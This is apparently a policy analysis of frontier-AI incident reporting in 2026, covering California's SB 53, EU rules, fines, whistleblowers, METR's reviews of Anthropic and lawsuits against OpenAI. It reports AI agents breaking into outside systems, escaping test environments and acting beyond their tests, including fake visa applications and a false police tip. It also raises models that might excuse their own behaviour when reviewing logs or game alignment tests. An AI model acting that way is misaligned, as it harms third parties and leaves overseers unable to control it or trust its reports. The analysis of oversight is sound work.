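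Public-records laws pose a different risk, because anyone can ask to see documents that an agency holds. SB 53 exempts developers' reports from California's public-records law, but companies that report to the White House task force would have to rely on general exemptions, such as those for trade secrets and classified information. These would probably cover most of a report, but a cautious company lawyer may want more certainty.

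Complete secrecy would also be a mistake, because nobody outside the government could tell whether officials had acted on a warning. SB 53 requires Cal OES to publish anonymised information about incidents every year, starting in 2027. Legislators could learn a great deal from yearly figures on how many reports an agency received, how quickly it read them and how often it acted, and publishing these figures would reveal little to spies.

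The task force has asked for much more openness than this. It told Anthropic to be immediately and fully transparent with the public and the organisations affected by its models' actions, according to its statement, which *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) published in full. That demand was sensible for fake visa applications but would be dangerous for a software flaw that nobody had fixed.

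### Too many recipients

Anthropic's October disclosure also shows how information about one company can end up in several places. The State Department heard about the visa applications, the Philadelphia police dealt with the false tip, and the task force received an account of all the incidents. A police officer who saw only the tip would have had little reason to suspect a wider problem with models acting outside their tests.

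Within the task force, Michael designs the reporting process, and Cairncross and Clayton run a working group on the accord with AI companies, according to Stan. The science advisers' study covers cybersecurity, biological risks, and the control of models. CAISSI tests the models. Officials have not publicly explained how a report sent to Michael would reach the people doing this other work.

Some division of reports among agencies is useful, because biologists and cybersecurity specialists rarely work in the same office. Kolt and colleagues thought it might be best to send reports to agencies that specialize in the relevant field. But a developer in an emergency should not have to work out which agency handles which danger. It would be better for one office to receive every report, keep a complete record, and forward each part to the right specialists within a few hours.

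### Sharing between countries

A model released in California is available in London and Tokyo the same day, so governments have good reason to warn each other. Their most recent attempt to organise such warnings is the Paris Call, signed on 9 November 2026. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine countries, including France, Japan and the United Kingdom, and nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. Anadolu Ajansı's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* (2026) lists six countries and ten companies, and says others could still sign. The United States, China, Google and Meta appear on neither list.

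The signatories committed to information sharing, reporting and early warning systems. They saw value in classifying incidents consistently and in promptly sharing information about serious cyber incidents, failures to control AI, and other early signs of serious harm. This is broader than the American state laws, which mostly require reports only after harm has happened. But the text sets no deadlines, and the signatories agreed only to explore whether a mechanism for cooperation would help. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* that the French safety group CeSIA thinks the declaration is too weak.

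CeSIA is right about the text, but a shared way of classifying incidents would still be useful. If the EU and Japan used the same severity scale, a Japanese official could tell immediately whether a warning from the EU was urgent.

A bigger practical obstacle is that most reports are confidential, and companies will be less open if they can't tell which foreign officials will read them. Governments could agree in advance on a short warning that gives the type of danger, its urgency and recommended precautions, but no trade secrets. Only countries with secure systems and their own testers would receive more detail. In the biology example, the short warning might also be worth sending to governments outside the group, including China's, since an outbreak would not stay in one country.

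Nuclear power offers a precedent for a binding duty to warn other governments. After the Chernobyl accident in April 1986, the Soviet Union said nothing publicly for two days, until monitors in Sweden had detected the radiation. That September, governments adopted a convention requiring them to notify each other of accidents that could spread radiation across borders. A similar convention for AI could cover stolen model weights, models that have escaped their developer's control, and newly discovered model abilities that threaten other countries. It would be harder to enforce, because governments can detect radiation that crosses their borders but have no comparable way to detect a dangerous model on a foreign company's servers.

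## Checking that reports are true and complete

Companies often have to file reports that could hurt them. A candid account of an incident can delay a launch, worry customers and help people who want to sue. Officials who receive an incomplete report may not know what it leaves out. Governments can respond by making it riskier to conceal information or by reducing the harm a company faces when it reports candidly.

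### How fines change the incentive

Suppose a developer with annual revenue of $50 billion discovers an incident that it must report to California and the EU. It expects honest reporting to cost $30 million in delayed sales, extra security work and legal claims. If it hides the incident and nobody finds out, it pays nothing. If officials find out, it pays the same $30 million plus a fine.

California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is about ten minutes' revenue for this company. The EU's maximum is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For this company that is $1.5 billion, or 11 days' revenue.

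expected cost of hiding = chance of detection × (fine + $30 million)

| Chance of detection | California's maximum ($1 million) | EU maximum ($1.5 billion) | An EU fine of a twentieth of the maximum ($75 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $0.3 million | $15 million | $1 million |
| 10% | $3 million | $153 million | $11 million |
| 50% | $16 million | $765 million | $53 million |
| Level at which honesty becomes cheaper | 97% | 2% | 29% |

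A company that cared only about money would hide the incident from California unless it was almost certain to be caught. With the EU's maximum fine, reporting the incident would be cheaper than hiding it even if officials discovered only one hidden incident in 50. But regulators seldom impose the maximum, and with a fine of $75 million they would have to discover nearly a third of hidden incidents to make reporting cheaper.

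The example leaves out the consciences of the company's staff and damage to the company's reputation, and many companies would report anyway. California could also count several violations, which would raise the total.

The chance of detection probably varies more than the size of the fine. Outsiders discovered the wiki and RubyGems incidents because OpenAI's agents left traces on other people's systems. A worrying result in an internal test leaves no traces outside the company, so officials may never hear of it unless an auditor or an employee tells them.

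### Penalties for false statements

The California penalty clause that Kodama and Chen quote allows fines for large developers that report incidents late, fail to publish or send a required document, make a false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, or break their own safety framework. The size of the fine depends on how serious the violation is. In the EU, the Commission can fine a developer that answers a formal request with incorrect, incomplete or misleading information.

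These rules work best when a company makes a specific claim that officials can check. SB 53 lets each company write its own framework, so a company may be able to defend itself by pointing to the framework's vague wording.

The Midas Project, which monitors AI companies, has accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 twice in this way. Its February 2026 complaint was about GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI had released without certain extra safeguards. OpenAI replied that its framework required them only for a model that both posed a high cyber risk and could operate alone for long periods, and that it believed this model could not operate alone for that long. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI rejected Midas's reading of the framework but accepted that the wording was "ambiguous".

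The second complaint, in September, was a simpler one about missing risk tiers. OpenAI had published a new framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, in May to comply with SB 53. Its contents page lists risk tiers for cyber offence, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control, and the company said it would assess each new model in all four categories and give it a tier from one to three. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that Midas found no tiers in the system cards for the next three releases, the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra.

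OpenAI said it was "confident" that it had complied. It had assessed GPT-5.6 and Astra under an older document, its Preparedness Framework, and rated Astra's cyber abilities "critical", the highest level. It described the new framework as explaining how its practices fit particular regulations. Midas objected that the older framework has no assessment for loss of control, which OpenAI's agents had demonstrated that summer.

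Anyone can confirm Midas's evidence that the tiers are missing from the system cards, but this does not show whether OpenAI assigned tiers privately. OpenAI seems to have broken its own framework if it assigned none, while if it did assign them, the dispute is about whether it had to publish them. California's Attorney General could find out whether it assigned them by asking for the assessments, but three violations would cost OpenAI at most $3 million.

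### Records

Officials can check a report against the underlying records only if the developer has kept them. The EU Code requires developers to keep their documentation of serious incidents for at least five years. SB 53 also has a five-year retention rule, but it covers only the full text of published documents, not the raw logs of what a model did.

Anthropic's search of its own logs shows that logs are valuable and that a company can easily miss something in them. In July the company scanned about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found the three break-ins that it disclosed. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the AI agents used to find the relevant transcripts overlooked a set. Staff noticed the missing set in August while gathering material for METR, the non-profit evaluator. It contained a fourth break-in, from January.

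Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access. Claude reviewed those and found no new incident as serious as the first four. At a minute each, the review would have taken a person about 85 years, so using a model was sensible. But a model that tends to excuse a certain kind of behaviour might also excuse it in the logs, so people should at least check a random sample.

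Anthropic's first disclosure was honest but incomplete. The company found the missing transcripts because someone else asked for them, which is a strong practical argument for outside review.

### Outside evaluators

An outside evaluator can read the evidence behind a report and say whether it supports the company's conclusions. The EU Code requires independent evaluation of new models unless a model is similar to one already judged safe enough. Under SB 53, large developers can comply by disclosing that they used no outside evaluators. Legislators added annual audits to the bill in July 2025 but later dropped them. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) warned that without outside verification, California might enforce the law only in fairly egregious cases.

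METR's work with Anthropic in 2026 is the best public evidence of what such reviews can achieve. METR reviewed Anthropic's February report on the risks of automated research and found that the report did not support its conclusion. In May, METR (2026) published that review alongside an updated one, which anticipated changes to the report.

In October METR reviewed a report in which Anthropic claimed that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models had been low as of July. METR thought the claim was probably right, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to do such harm. It attributed less of the low risk to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". METR was also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

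METR had read an internal version of the report, which included examples that Anthropic left out of the public one. These examples led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, though it still considered the risk low.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, describe their work as "relatively lightweight" and based only on the internal report. Anthropic could have redacted the review or stopped its publication. It did neither, and METR made only minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments. But a less confident company could have used the same terms to suppress a bad review, and the public might never have known that it existed.

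The terms have since improved. On 15 October, Anthropic began giving six METR staff nearly the same access to its internal systems as its own risk team, along with company hardware and office space. Anthropic has no veto over the publication of their risk analysis, according to 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*. The company can still redact confidential information, but under the terms described in METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR may disclose that Anthropic has made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them.

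METR agreed in that review that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. In August Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two, and the company called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. The public statement was consistent with the private estimate, but gave readers little idea how close the company was to doubling its research speed.

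The newsletter writer SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority it has granted. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. An accountant with comparable ties might have to decline the audit. These are good reasons not to treat METR as a regulator, but Gyges goes too far in dismissing its reviews, which contain criticism that Anthropic is unlikely to have welcomed.

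The AI risk researcher Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that, for loss of control, auditors lack standard claims to verify and settled ways to verify them, a problem that more independence would not solve. For example, a company may report good scores on an alignment test simply because training taught the model to do well on it. She would rather see the evidence published, so that many researchers can debate it, than rely on a few auditors whose opinions nobody else can check.

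California has begun to create an AI auditing profession. Governor Newsom has signed SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent organisations that assess AI systems, and AB 1405, which creates a state register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence. Neither law, as described in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), requires frontier developers to hire an auditor. The Institute for Security and Technology expects that building up a supply of certified assessors will take several years.

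### Official powers to demand documents and models

Officials who suspect that a report is incomplete need a way to get the rest. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, require access to a model to test it, and fine a company that refuses. It demanded documents in its autumn inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic.

Cal OES cannot make such demands, but California's Attorney General can issue subpoenas under his general powers, and he sent several to OpenAI after the Hugging Face breach. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI replied with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, and that it refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. No court has ruled on these allegations.

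According to the complaint, OpenAI told the Attorney General's office in response to the subpoenas that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. SB 53 does not cover harmless losses of control, so Californians learned the number only because of an investigation.

The complaint also shows that any power to demand information is limited by what the developer knows. OpenAI maintains that it learned of the Hugging Face attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later. By that account, an official who had asked OpenAI about ongoing incidents on the first day would not have learned of the attack, even though OpenAI answered honestly.

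### Whistleblowers

Employees can tell officials about problems that a company has hidden or that its managers have chosen not to look into. SB 53 protects California-based employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. Such an employee may report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague who can investigate. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company poses a specific and substantial danger through a catastrophic risk, or has broken SB 53. Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports and send monthly updates to the person who made the report.

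Other employees in California have narrower protection under an older law, which covers reports of illegal conduct. Suppose an engineer who maintains the company's servers notices that agents could easily escape from a test environment. If the company has broken no law, neither statute protects the engineer for telling the Attorney General. A member of the risk team who reported the same weakness would be protected if the weakness could lead to a catastrophe. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticised late amendments that narrowed eligibility and weakened the safeguards.

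The word "illusion" is too strong, since the risk team is the group most likely to know about a dangerous test result. But after the escapes of 2026, leaving out the engineers who build and run the test environments is hard to justify.

In the EU, signatories of the Code promise not to retaliate against people who give the authorities information about systemic risks. They must also remind workers of their whistleblower policy every year. Anyone can write to the AI Office through an online tool. Since August, employees whose contracts fall under EU law have also had enforceable protection, but most people who train frontier models work in the United States, so this protection helps relatively few of them.

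OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October shows how hard such cases can be to judge from outside. The company announced on 9 October that it had fired Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni for a "breach of trust", saying an investigation had found that they broke its rules on sensitive information. According to the Associated Press, the three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said managers had objected to how he communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

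Either account could be true, and the evidence that would show which one is right is confidential. Companies need rules on sensitive information, and an employee can break them while raising a legitimate concern. Even if Korbak is entirely right, SB 53 might not protect the three, because an outside evaluator is not among the recipients it lists. They would have had a much stronger claim to protection if they had taken a serious concern to the Attorney General instead.

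Legislators could add evaluators to the list of organisations to which employees may disclose secrets. Including any organisation that calls itself an evaluator would be reckless, but California's new register of auditors could eventually identify suitable ones. Employees would still need courage to report, because the law usually protects them only by letting them sue after they lose their jobs.

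### Safe harbours

A safe harbour would make honest reporting cheaper in the earlier example. Suppose $20 million of the $30 million consists of fines and legal claims arising from the incident itself, and a company that reports promptly no longer has to pay them. Reporting then costs $10 million, while a company that hides the incident and gets caught still pays the full $30 million plus the fine for hiding it. With California's maximum fine of $1 million, reporting becomes cheaper than hiding once the chance of detection passes 32%, compared with 97% without the safe harbour. With an EU fine of $75 million, the threshold falls from 29% to under 10%.

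This protection would do far more in California than a modest increase in the fine. Only legislators could provide it in full, because a regulator cannot waive a victim's right to sue. The same restriction limits the federal advice of 12 November. SB 53 does not reward companies for reporting early.

A badly designed safe harbour would let a careless company escape responsibility just by reporting an incident. A company should qualify only if it reports the incident before learning that someone else is about to expose it, preserves its records, answers follow-up questions and repairs the fault. Deliberate concealment should disqualify it, and perhaps a second incident with the same cause should too.

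The law should also protect the report but not the facts in it, so that victims could still prove their case with server logs and witnesses. Some victims would lose useful evidence, and legislators could compensate them from a fund that developers pay into.

### The "trust but verify" design

California's law already combines some of these checks, following a principle that *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) called "trust but verify". Newsom commissioned that report after vetoing SB 1047. The Carnegie Endowment report that Ziosi co-wrote, published in November 2026, explains how the state could apply this principle.

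The companies have most of the expertise, so the law leaves them to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them. Government bodies then verify what the companies say about the risks and how well the practices work. The Carnegie report presents this as a way for legislators to act now and use the resulting evidence to write better rules later. Otherwise, they may lock in rules that do not work by acting too early, or leave the public exposed by waiting.

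Its main recommendations are that California get better information on serious incidents, prepare for automated AI research, and build up the organisations that can evaluate models and assess companies. It also recommends that officials settle practical questions early, such as how much detail a safety framework needs and how to sort urgent incident reports from routine ones.

Supporters of light regulation would add little to this. AEI considers compulsory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, from the libertarian think tank Reason Foundation, calls on the state to keep its definition of a frontier model up to date.

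The main objection from the other side is that companies set the standard by which officials judge them. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project told Forlini that it is "totally up to them to choose what the rules are". A company that promises less has fewer promises to break, which over time gives every developer a reason to make its framework vaguer.

On 18 November, Newsom's administration published recommendations that go beyond reporting. They came from the state's Government Operations Agency, which had consulted four outside experts and Cal OES. The agency proposes that the state set minimum standards for all AI companies and require independent testing during training, development and deployment. The proposals would let officials order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and limit the use of AI to design its own successors. OpenAI had also argued in August that the rules should go beyond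 reporting, according to Fortune (2026).

If the state set standards, companies would no longer benefit from making vague promises, but officials would face the problem Cotra describes of having to choose measurements that the science does not yet support. California could start with requirements that do not depend on unsettled science, such as requiring companies to keep complete logs, assign every risk tier they have said they will assign, and let an outsider read the private version of each risk report.

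The strongest criticism of "trust but verify" in practice is that California has so far relied much more on trust than on verification. When the Carnegie report appeared, the state had no power to test models and did not require audits. Few people have the expertise it lacks, and they move between government and AI companies. One of the report's writers now works at Cal OES, another works at Anthropic, and one of its advisers has gone to OpenAI. This does not discredit their earlier work, but California will need strict rules on conflicts of interest if it relies on such a small group.

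### Enforcement so far

By early December 2026, neither California nor the European Commission had announced a fine under its frontier AI rules. Most of the public action in the United States followed the Hugging Face breach and relied on older laws.

| Date in 2026 | Who acted | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| August | A coalition of 15 states | Demanded information from OpenAI |
| 24 August | Alabama's Attorney General | Announced a subpoena to OpenAI |
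| 12 November | Four advocacy groups | Sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI businesses |
| 15 November | California's Attorney General | Sued OpenAI |

The coalition, which included Pennsylvania's attorney general, accused OpenAI of failing to test its technology responsibly (Pennsylvania Attorney General, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). Alabama's attorney general then opened an investigation into what he called a "complete lack of oversight" (Alabama Attorney General, 2026). Both are Republicans, while California's attorney general is a Democrat, so concern about the breach crossed party lines.

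The California suit relies on the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. The California Attorney General's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses OpenAI of misleading and endangering the public by testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. OpenAI had told the public that it ran such tests under strict control, which the state argues was untrue. These older laws suit the case better than SB 53 because they do not require a death, an injury or a billion dollars of damage. They also let a judge order OpenAI to change how it tests models, which would probably matter more to the company than a $1 million fine.

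The advocacy groups sue under the same unfair competition law and ask only for a court order, not money. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) extends the argument to five developers and cites further incidents, including an attempt to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library. The parties may dispute early on whether the groups can show that these incidents harmed them, which the Attorney General does not have to show.

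Both cases could take years. If the cases survive early motions to dismiss, the plaintiffs can demand internal records and question employees under oath, and a judge can penalise a company that withholds evidence. California may therefore learn more about the 80 losses of control from a lawsuit under its older laws than from any report filed under SB 53.
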